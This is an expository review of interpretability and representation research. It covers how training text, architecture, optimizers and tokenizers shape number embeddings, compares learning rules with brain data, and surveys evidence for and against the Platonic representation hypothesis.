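Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer under ten conditions to see which parts of the text produce separable classes. In some, they cut each text into segments containing at most one, two or eight numbers, and prevented the model from using information from other segments. In others, they limited the model to windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens instead of the usual 1,024. They also replaced the numbers in each text with a sequence of numbers from other documents, or replaced each number independently with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies.

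| Training condition | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Number sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Random numbers | chance |

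All ten conditions produced nearly identical peaks. Even the model trained on random numbers had them, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to create peaks but not separable classes.

The intermediate conditions suggest that the model learns about numbers from two sources. With sequences from other documents, the surrounding words no longer match the numbers, so the remaining 28.8% must come from the order of the numbers. With one number per segment, the model can learn only from the words around each number, which gives 45.0% (and 85.9% for T = 2). Neither source alone comes close to the original 85.4%. But cutting a text into segments also shortens the context, so not all of the drop to 45.0% is due to the missing numbers.

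The one-number condition resembles Karkada and colleagues' test with deleted month pairs, but here the researchers retrained a language model. The result also suggests that simple co-occurrence only partly explains how models embed numbers. For T = 10, word2vec trained on the original text reached a κ of 29.3%, and vectors built from pointwise mutual information reached 27.1%. The transformer did better than both even when no two numbers appeared together in training.

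The original model and the random-number model differed in embedding geometry, and the original also learned much faster when Fu and colleagues trained both further on adding six-digit and nine-digit numbers. This doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding table, because a model that has seen only random numbers has missed everything else that text teaches about numbers, including what its later layers would have learned.

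### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

Next, the researchers kept the text the same and compared the transformer with Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 (another recent recurrent model), and the LSTM. They trained all but the LSTM with both AdamW, the usual optimizer, and Muon, a newer one designed for the weight matrices of hidden layers.

| Architecture | κ for T = 10 with Muon | κ for T = 10 with AdamW |
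|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | – | 39% |

Recurrence alone doesn't explain the LSTM's failure, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. Much of the failure seems to come from the LSTM's lack of *residual connections*, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Adding them raised κ from chance to 85% for T = 2 and to 39% for T = 10. It also made the within-class scatter more even, reducing the ratio between the widest and narrowest directions from 8,569 to 1,048.

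Fu and colleagues conclude that the LSTM's problem was its architecture, not its capacity, because a 4-layer version gave the same result as the 12-layer one. But testing a smaller network doesn't show whether a larger one would have succeeded. The LSTM had 101 million weights outside the embedding table, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other models, and it was the only one trained with dropout. The residual connections are stronger evidence that architecture mattered, because they changed the outcome in an otherwise similar network.

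Muon produced more separable classes in the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, while AdamW did slightly better in Mamba-2. The best architecture for T = 10 depends on the optimizer. Mamba-2's gap of 3.4 percentage points might disappear with more training runs, but the transformer's gap of 13.3 points is less likely to.

These differences in the embedding table must have arisen indirectly, because AdamW trained the table in both sets of runs, with the same learning rate. In the Muon runs, Muon trained only the weight matrices in the other layers. The comparison therefore shows that how the later layers learn can change the geometry of the embedding table, but it doesn't show what would happen if Muon trained the table itself. It also used only one set of learning rates for each optimizer, and a better-tuned AdamW might narrow the gap. The next section covers optimizer comparisons in image and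 molecular models.

### Addition with one token or several

Separable classes can also develop without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems alone, using 3 billion tokens and two random starts for each optimizer. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and could span several tokens. In the other, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token.

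With nine digits, κ was nearly perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10 under both optimizers. A further test, for a circle, involved projecting the table onto two dimensions and classifying each number by its angle, which gave the last digit with 84% accuracy. With single-token numbers, accuracy on this test was 11%, about the same as guessing, and κ stayed near chance. The periods of the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random start.

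The proposed explanation is that adding numbers that span several tokens requires the model to compute sums modulo 1,000. In 747,586 + 512,830, for example, each number is split into two tokens. The last tokens, 586 and 830, add up to 1,416, so the last token of the answer is 416 and the model carries 1. The next pair gives 747 + 512 + 1 = 1,260, so the next token is 260, and the answer is 1,260,416. Both 416 and 260 are remainders after division by 1,000. These remainders determine the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, because all three numbers divide 1,000. When the sums fit in a single token, they never reach 1,000, so the task does not favour these periods.

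However, the two tasks differ in other ways. There are only about 500,000 single-token problems, and the model saw each roughly a thousand times, so it could memorise the answers instead of learning to add. With AdamW, one of the two runs suddenly began to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did.

A second experiment removed part of this difference by using the same task, six-digit addition, with two tokenizers. The model developed the peaks and separable classes when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. However, the second tokenizer needs a far larger table to hold the six-digit numbers.

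In ordinary models the tokenizer affects both the input and the output. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated these two effects. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition and chose independently, for the problem and for the answer, whether to represent each number as a single token or as separate digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order so that the model could work out each digit before it needed the next.

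The format of the answer mattered most. Models that answered digit by digit learned quickly and reliably however the problem was written, but models that gave the whole answer in one token did not. Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the embeddings at the equals sign, just before the answer. In the digit-by-digit models, the probes could recover the first digit, but their accuracy on the other two was near chance. In the whole-number models, they could recover all three digits by the last layer. When the digits were in the normal order, the first digit depended on carries from the others, and the later digits became easier to recover in the digit-by-digit models too.

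This supports the view that the output a model must produce shapes its embeddings, although these probes tested hidden layers instead of the token table. In Fu and colleagues' models, the token table is linked especially directly to the output because all the models use *tied embeddings*, in which one matrix serves as both the token embedding table and the readout. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tied tables resemble the readouts of comparable untied models more than they resemble those models' input tables, because signals from the output dominate early in training. The number geometry may therefore reflect the needs of predicting numbers more than those of reading them. In a model with separate tables, wraparound at the output would not affect the input table as directly.

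The number base matters too. On six-digit addition, the transformer's probes were perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10 in base 10 and for T = 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but stayed at chance in base 16. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in the section on modular addition learned circles for 59 and 97, which are prime and can't be split either. Addition modulo 16 also does contain a smaller problem, whether the answer is even or odd.

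### Larger models and other model families

Of the four influences, the evidence is clearest for the training text, because κ changed in graded steps while the model stayed the same. Residual connections can also matter, and the optimizer has an effect, though its direction varies. The tokenizer results come from models trained only on addition, so they don't show how much the tokenizer matters when a model learns from ordinary text.

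Results from one group of small models also can't establish which remainders language models in general represent. In the 300-million-parameter transformer, probes for T = 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. Fu and colleagues then tested eight published models.

| Model | κ for T = 3 | κ for T = 7 | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | −3.5% | −9.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.3% | −7.1% | 99.8% |
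| Llama-3-8B | 99.8% | −10.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 98.8% | 84.4% | 99.9% |

The larger models have separable classes even for remainders that don't depend on the last digit. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the smallest GPT-2 did better than the researchers' own, larger transformer for T = 10. The published models also differ in training text, training length and tokenizer, so we can't tell from the table which of these was responsible.

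Other studies have found that different model families represent numbers in similar ways. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that they shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. RSA scores between models were also consistently higher for number tokens than for a random sample of other tokens. The shared frequencies are weak evidence of a shared understanding of numbers, because the peaks can come solely from how often each token occurs. The study's probes provide better evidence, since they recovered the exact value of numbers they had not trained on with over 90% accuracy for most of the layers and models tested.

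To test whether a model uses such patterns, Zhou and colleagues removed the components with periods of about 10 or less from the layer outputs of a GPT-2-XL that they had trained further on addition. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27.1%. They also trained a smaller GPT-2 on addition from random weights, and it reached only 54% accuracy. With a pretrained model's token table, kept fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs. But the table contained everything the pretrained model had learned about each number, so the improvement can't be attributed to the peaks alone.

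In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that the number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B barely resemble the waves usually seen in other models, including smaller ones from the same family. Yet the model made errors only 0.05% of the time when adding two numbers below 500.

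## Networks trained by different learning rules

The choice of optimizer can affect a transformer's number embeddings, but an optimizer only determines how training uses the gradients from backpropagation. Neuroscientists also study learning rules that don't use backpropagation, because the standard form is hard to reconcile with the biology of the brain. Many embeddings can support the same function, and the learning rule helps determine which one a network learns. If each rule left a recognisable pattern, researchers could look for it in brain recordings to find out how the brain learns.

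### How four rules change a weight

Suppose a hidden unit has an activity of 4. It receives an input of 3 from the layer below and drives an output unit through a weight of 5. The output is 0.4 too low. The learning rules differ in how they change the weight on that input.

*Backpropagation* sends the error of 0.4 back through the weight of 5, so the hidden unit's error is 0.4 × 5 = 2. Multiplying this by the input of 3 gives a weight increase proportional to 6. For a brain to do this, its feedback connections would have to match its forward connections in strength, which many neuroscientists find implausible.

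*Feedback alignment* replaces the 5 with a fixed random number. If that number is −1, the change is proportional to −1.2, which increases the error. The rule can still work because the forward weights tend to align with the random ones during training.

In *predictive coding*, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. The network first adjusts its activities over several steps to reduce the prediction errors, then changes each weight using the error that remains at the weight's own unit. If the prediction for the hidden unit is 3.5, the error is 0.5 and the change is proportional to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

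A *Hebbian* rule strengthens connections between units that are active together. If the two units have activities of 4 and 3, the change is proportional to 4 × 3 = 12, whatever the error at the output. *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP) is a version of this rule for units that fire in brief spikes. It strengthens a connection if the input unit fires just before the receiving unit and weakens it if the order is reversed. The effect shrinks as the time between the spikes grows.

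### What theory predicts for a linear network

Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, placed five rules in one family with two adjustable parameters, γ and η. They used a linear network with one hidden layer, in which the output also sends feedback of strength γ to the hidden layer. Training compares the network's activity when it gives its own answer with its activity when the output is fixed at the correct answer. With γ close to 0, the rule is ordinary gradient descent; with γ = 1, it is contrastive Hebbian learning; and with γ = −1, it resembles predictive coding. The parameter η adds Hebbian learning when positive and anti-Hebbian learning when negative.

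The network learned which of 15 properties each of eight plants and animals has. Each object had its own input unit, so the oak's input was no more similar to the pine's than to a bird's. Any such similarity in the hidden layer had to come from the correct answers.

Networks learned the task perfectly across the whole range of γ, but their similarity matrices differed. Negative feedback emphasised the broad distinction between plants and animals, while positive feedback emphasised fine distinctions, such as oak versus pine. Networks with strong Hebbian learning also answered perfectly, but their hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy.

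The update equations explain the effect of γ. If the weights start very small, each distinction in the hierarchy behaves like a single path through the network, with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. Training stops when ab equals s, the strength of that distinction in the correct answers:

change in a ∝ b(s − ab)

change in b ∝ a(s − ab) + γb(s² − a²b²)

With γ = 0, the two weights grow together and a² ends up equal to s. Positive feedback adds to the growth of b, especially when s is large. When b is larger, a smaller a gives the same product, so broad distinctions take up less of the hidden layer. Negative feedback has the opposite effect.

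The table gives the results of these equations for a simple hierarchy of eight objects. One property belongs to all eight objects, two belong to four each, four belong to two each, and eight belong to one each. The value of s is 2.65 for the broadest distinction and 1 for the finest.

| Rule | γ | a² for the broadest distinction, relative to the finest |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to predictive coding | −1 | 6.4 |
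| Gradient descent | 0 | 2.6 |
| Contrastive Hebbian | 1 | 1.3 |

All three networks compute the same function, so here we can tell the learning rule from the embeddings. But this works only if we know the network's starting weights, which nobody knows for a brain. By the same equations, gradient descent can produce any ratio between 1 and 7 if one layer starts with much larger weights than the other.

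The order and timing of a network's learning also provide evidence about its learning rule. Under gradient descent, the network learned broad distinctions well before fine ones, as children do. With γ = −1, it learned all but the finest distinctions at about the same time. Cao and colleagues found that a range of rules around gradient descent matched the observations of children, while strong Hebbian learning did not. Such evidence can therefore rule out some rules while leaving several possible.

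### One image classifier and three brains

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained copies of a small convolutional network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each with a different learning rule (backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or STDP). An untrained copy with random weights served as a control, because the architecture alone makes the network represent some images as more alike than others. The brain data came from three people who viewed 720 photographs of objects in an fMRI scanner.

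Leutenegger used RSA to compare the network's first convolutional layer with V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins. Leutenegger also compared the third convolutional layer with LOC, an area that responds to objects, and the first fully connected layer with IT, a later visual area.

| Condition | Test accuracy | RSA score, V1 | RSA score, LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
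| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The untrained network matched V1 best. At LOC, three of the four trained networks beat it, but no trained network reliably beat another. At IT, no two conditions differed reliably.

All the scores are very low, partly because the brain data are noisy. At V1, each person's similarity matrix had an average correlation of only 0.051 with the mean of the other two. The average brightness of each photograph alone scored 0.054. Scores also depended heavily on the layer. The untrained network's fully connected layer scored 0.102 at V1, almost twice as high as its first layer.

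Even a clear difference between the trained networks would be hard to attribute to the rules. The networks differed widely in accuracy, so a score could reflect how much a network had learned instead of how it learned. The feedback-alignment and STDP networks also started with weights about 2.4 times as large as the untrained control's. In the predictive-coding and STDP networks, backpropagation trained the fully connected layers, including the one that Leutenegger compared with IT. Their accuracies of 56.7% and 57.4% therefore show how well a readout trained by backpropagation can use the convolutional features, but not that either rule can train a whole classifier.

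Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, followed the same kind of network through training. After correction of a software error, the score for the match with V1 fell by 0.040 under predictive coding and by 0.031 under backpropagation. In the original analysis, backpropagation seemed to destroy 90% of the match in one pass through the data, while predictive coding and STDP lost only 25% and 31%. Leutenegger withdrew that finding in August 2026 after discovering the error. The normalisation layers in the predictive-coding and STDP networks had kept readjusting to each batch of test images, which hid the change.

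The correction also revealed that predictive coding had changed the first layer's weights by only about 2% of their initial size and had never updated the third layer. Yet this network beat the untrained one at LOC, where Leutenegger used the third layer. Its advantage must have come from something else, such as the statistics stored in the normalisation layers, so we can learn little from it about predictive coding as a learning rule.

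### Why the untrained network won at V1

The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide but were tested on photographs at 224 pixels. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), the untrained network's lead over the backpropagation-trained network at V1 was 0.030 at 224 pixels but disappeared at 32. The lead remained when the photographs were limited to 32 pixels' worth of detail and then enlarged, so the extra detail did not cause it.

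A reanalysis in November 2026, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), traced much of the untrained network's lead to how the data were normalised. Standardising each network unit, so that all units had the same mean and spread across the photographs, put backpropagation ahead by 0.011. Across 28 combinations of reasonable analysis choices, the untrained network was clearly ahead in five and backpropagation in nine, with no clear winner in the other 14.

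The choice matters because some *voxels*, the small volumes of tissue that fMRI measures, respond more strongly than others to almost every photograph. If researchers leave this common pattern in the data, two photographs that both evoke strong responses have similar response patterns, whatever they show. RSA then mostly compares how strongly each photograph drives the system, which in V1 depends on the photograph's contrast.

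Leutenegger tested the explanation on a second dataset, in which eight people had viewed 515 photographs. With the standard normalisation, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. When Leutenegger left in the common pattern, the untrained network led by 0.116, as predicted in advance, and the lead appeared in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength from both similarity matrices eliminated the lead.

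Leutenegger also predicted each voxel's response from the first layer's features using regression, which can give more weight to useful features. The network trained with backpropagation did better than the untrained network and those trained with the other three rules at every level of spatial detail. At the finest level, its predictions had a typical correlation of 0.088 with the measured responses, compared with about 0.043 for the untrained network. But simple measurements of brightness and contrast reached 0.111, so none of the networks was a particularly good model of V1.

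At LOC, the advantage of backpropagation over no training was more robust. It was positive in all 36 versions of the analysis that Leutenegger ran on the first dataset, and statistically clear in 20. In six larger networks trained on ImageNet, however, the benefit of training was not consistently clear at LOC. These comparisons provide some evidence that training affects the embeddings, but they don't show which rule the brain is more likely to use.

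### Muon and Adam

Comparing optimizers such as Adam and Muon avoids some of these problems, because both get every layer's gradient from backpropagation. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its typical recent size. Muon treats a layer's gradient as a matrix, finds the separate directions in which it would change the layer, and gives them all equal strength.

For example, suppose that the gradient is a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It has a strength of 3 along the direction (1, 1), which the two inputs share, and 1 along (1, −1), which distinguishes them. Without their running averages, the optimizers would use it as follows:

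| Optimizer | Rows of the update | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam makes the individual entries equal, which here removes the distinguishing direction altogether. Muon makes the directions equal.

This suggests that Muon should spread embeddings over more directions. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, measured the spread with the *effective rank*,

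exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of the embeddings' total squared size that lies along direction i. Two equal directions give an effective rank of 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.38. Averaged over layers, the effective rank of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. For ViT-S, an image-classifying transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with stochastic gradient descent and 1.9 with Adam.

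They also measured the *margin*, which is the score that a linear probe gives the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. At the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with stochastic gradient descent. The models trained with Muon also performed better overall on blurred or noisy images and misspelled text.

To test transfer, Ruan and colleagues froze ViT-S and a ResNet-18 and trained new linear classifiers on their embeddings to recognise flowers, food, cars and types of land in satellite images. Networks trained with Muon matched or beat those trained with the other optimizers in all eight combinations of network and task. Language models trained with Muon also did better after further training on instructions, even though this stage used Adam for both groups.

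These experiments gave each optimizer the same amount of training, but the models may not have reached the same loss. Muon trains faster, so some of its advantage could come from its models having learned more. Effective rank is also easy to misread, because it can rise or fall after a change that leaves the network's function the same. A single direction with extremely large values, like those Delisle and Tan found in language models, can also push it close to 1.

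Ruan and colleagues did compare the optimizers at equal loss, but only in a theorem about a one-layer classifier. Its classes come in groups of n, such as breeds of dog. Each input has a part of size a that it shares with its group and a part of size b that is unique to its class. Training makes the classifier's scores separate both the groups and the classes within them. The ratio of these two separations is

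Muon: √(a²n + b²) / b

Adam: 1 + an/b

If a equals b and each group has 100 classes, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Adam relies much more than Muon on the difference between groups, as in the two-by-two example. When there are many groups and classes, Muon has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than Adam at every level of loss. Muon also outperforms gradient descent, except when the loss is extremely small.

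The theorem is about the effective rank of the scores themselves. Two classifiers whose scores differ in this way assign different probabilities, so they compute different functions. The result explains how an optimizer can affect what a classifier learns, but it doesn't show whether Muon and Adam would produce different embeddings if they learned the same function.

Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in networks that recognise objects from points in three-dimensional space. In one architecture, the effective rank of the last layer was about twice as high with Muon as with Adam. Accuracy also rose from 76.9% to 82.1%, so the two networks were not equally good, and Stupariu and Manolache do not claim that the higher rank caused the improvement. On molecules, Muon reduced the error for nine of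 12 chemical properties in one dataset but did worse than Adam in another.

### An evolved skull and its copy

A much more controlled comparison comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and distance from the centre and output its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then randomly changed the parent networks' weights and connections to create the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull, although nobody had set out to make one.

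Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical. Each picture shows its network's output at every pixel position, so we can see the network's whole function at a glance, which is impossible for a language model.

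We can also draw the activity of each hidden unit as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted. Some units corresponded to recognisable parts such as the eyes or mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the hidden units' pictures formed an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, a test they call a *weight sweep*. In the evolved network, changing certain weights opened and closed the mouth or made the skull wink, and most changes kept the skull recognisable and symmetrical. In the other network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning and usually broke the symmetry.

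They call the second kind of network *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured because it uses separate mechanisms to draw the two sides of the skull when one could draw both, and entangled because changing one part disturbs unrelated parts. They hypothesise that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to end up this way, and that this makes it harder for them to generalise and to learn new things.

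The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues examined principal components and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because the features could be tidy but spread across units, in which case looking at single units would miss them. The difference also appeared for two other Picbreeder pictures and with ordinary ReLU networks.

The weight sweeps are good evidence that the two networks would respond differently to further changes. They are weaker evidence about how each network generates the original skull, because every sweep replaces the network with one that computes a different function. Kumar and colleagues also judged the sweeps by eye and chose which ones to display, although they published the full set.

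The experiment also does not separate the effect of gradient descent from the effect of training toward a fixed target. The evolved network developed over a long history in which symmetry appeared first, then a face and finally a skull, while the other network was trained on the finished picture from the start. In earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary algorithm produced much larger and less economical networks when it had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the method of changing the weights.

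Results from these networks may not apply to large models. Each network learned a single picture, so little in its training favored learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, but have not tested, the possibility that a network trained on many skulls might find one shared rule, and that large models could similarly unify their knowledge as they train on more data.

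Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave the answer 10 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They reply that this doesn't rule out fracturing, because a newer model might have separate methods that cover more cases, just as the trained network draws a perfect skull despite being fractured. But mistakes don't establish fracturing either, because a model could use one method of addition for everything and still fail to extract the right numbers from a sentence about geese.

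Interventions can test the idea more directly by checking whether a model uses the same internal steps in different contexts. For example, Feucht and colleagues intervened on Llama-3.1-8B and showed that it reuses ordinary addition for calculations with months. This is only one skill in one model, but it shows that gradient descent can produce the kind of reuse that was missing from the copied skull.

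## Vision and language models compared with one another

The two skull networks produced the same image with very different hidden layers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that large, general-purpose networks, by contrast, tend to converge on a shared representation of the world if they are capable enough. They expect this whatever the networks' architecture, objective or data, even if one was trained only on images and another only on text. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the models recover the objects that cast them.

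### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks' representations may converge. First, few representations work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks can come closer to it. Third, networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this preference to grow with size. Their argument depends heavily on the third reason because larger networks also have more ways to compute the same function, as Theiss and colleagues pointed out.

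Huh and colleagues also worked out what models would converge on in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one text. Two images then occur close together exactly as often as the two matching texts do, so the two pairs have the same pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of co-occurrence that explained the circle of months. Some models learn by distinguishing observations that occurred together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the dot products of their embeddings equal the PMI plus a constant, whether the data are images or texts. As a real example, they derived one layout of colours from co-occurrence in photographs and another from language models, and both roughly matched human perception.

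Real images and texts do not correspond one to one, because it is hard to photograph an idea like "I believe in the freedom of speech" clearly, and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree only as far as their data share information.

### Counting shared neighbours

To test the idea, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They then compared neighbours. For each pair i, they found the k images closest to its image in the vision model and the k captions closest to its caption in the language model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score is the average overlap:

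score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(vision) ∩ Nᵢ(language)| / k

Here is an invented example with five pairs. The vision model pays more attention to the scenery and the language model to the subject.

| Image and caption | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | surfer, ship | dog on a sofa, surfer | 1 of 2 |
| Dog on a sofa | cat, dog on a beach | dog on a beach, cat | 2 of 2 |
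| Surfer on a beach | dog on a beach, ship | ship, dog on a beach | 2 of 2 |
| Cat on a sofa | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | 2 of 2 |
| Ship at sea | surfer, dog on a beach | surfer, dog on a beach | 2 of 2 |

Each list starts with the nearest neighbour. The score is 0.9 for k = 2 but 0.4 for k = 1, because only the cat and the ship have the same nearest neighbour in both models. Unrelated embeddings would score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 1.

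With k = 10, Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also agreed more with each other. But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, well above the 0.01 expected by chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score indicates strong or weak alignment.

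### What unrelated embeddings score

The other common measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), the relative of RSA that Rangamani and Unal applied to regression networks. If X and Y hold the two models' embeddings, one row per input, with the average embedding subtracted,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It is 1 if the centred similarity matrices match up to scale.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA can be high even for unrelated embeddings. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so in both models' similarity matrices, each input resembles itself and almost nothing else. This makes the matrices look alike. For two unrelated sets of n random embeddings of width d, in which all directions vary equally, CKA is roughly d/(n + d).

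| Width of both embeddings | CKA by chance, 1,024 inputs | Neighbour score by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Trained embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower. Gröger and colleagues measure it by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer go with their own captions. This preserves each model's embeddings but breaks any connection between the two models. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescale the real score s:

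calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models offer 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues also take the best match across layers in each shuffle.

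They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards, when they saw no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

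Neighbour scores persist after calibration partly because their chance level does not depend on width, which leaves little to correct. Calibration mostly removes the growth in global similarity as models improve, but a pair of models can still have a similar global layout.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) explains why two models might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. If an embedding is a sum of directions for an object's attributes, such as "animal" and "outdoors", and these directions are nearly at right angles, then the dot product of two embeddings depends on the attributes they share, weighted by how strongly the model represents each one. The weights differ between models, which changes the distances, but two objects that share many attributes are neighbours in both models.

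Bangachev and colleagues also suggest that wider models really are more alike, because extra dimensions let the attribute directions interfere less. But shuffling the captions should not remove a real similarity. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is consistent with such an effect, though probably not a large one.

### Local, global or just coarse?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, You, Jang and colleagues connected each model's 1,024 points with the shortest possible network of links, called a *minimum spanning tree*, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration.

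They take this as evidence of global convergence, but the tree is less global than it sounds because it always links each point to its nearest neighbour and uses short links where possible elsewhere. The 0.97 correlation between the tree scores and the neighbour scores is therefore unsurprising.

Their results on distance are more informative. They gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. Under a moderate penalty, which gives a 10% disagreement a weight of 0.39, neighbour scores fell to 39% of their original value and tree scores to 35%. A stricter penalty necessarily lowers the scores, but it also flattened their increase with model capability. This supports Gröger and colleagues' conclusion about distances.

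*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the "local" reading. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, and in such a small collection the nearest image may not be very similar. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million images and captions, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so searching more items does not by itself eliminate agreement. The score for vision and language models was also stable when k stayed at 1% of the collection.

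Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also tested whether short captions explained the difference, using descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between a vision model and a language model was 83–92% of its value between two vision models, but RSA was only 51–58%. Keeping only the first three principal components of each model raised the RSA score from 0.55 to 0.75. A high score can therefore come from a few dominant directions, as it did in the network with one easy and one hard feature.

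All three groups find that vision and language models are more similar in which inputs they place together than in the exact distances between them. The groups disagree about whether this similarity extends to close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues have the better evidence here because they searched much larger collections. The other two groups also tested videos, but their image–caption results all come from the original 1,024 pairs.

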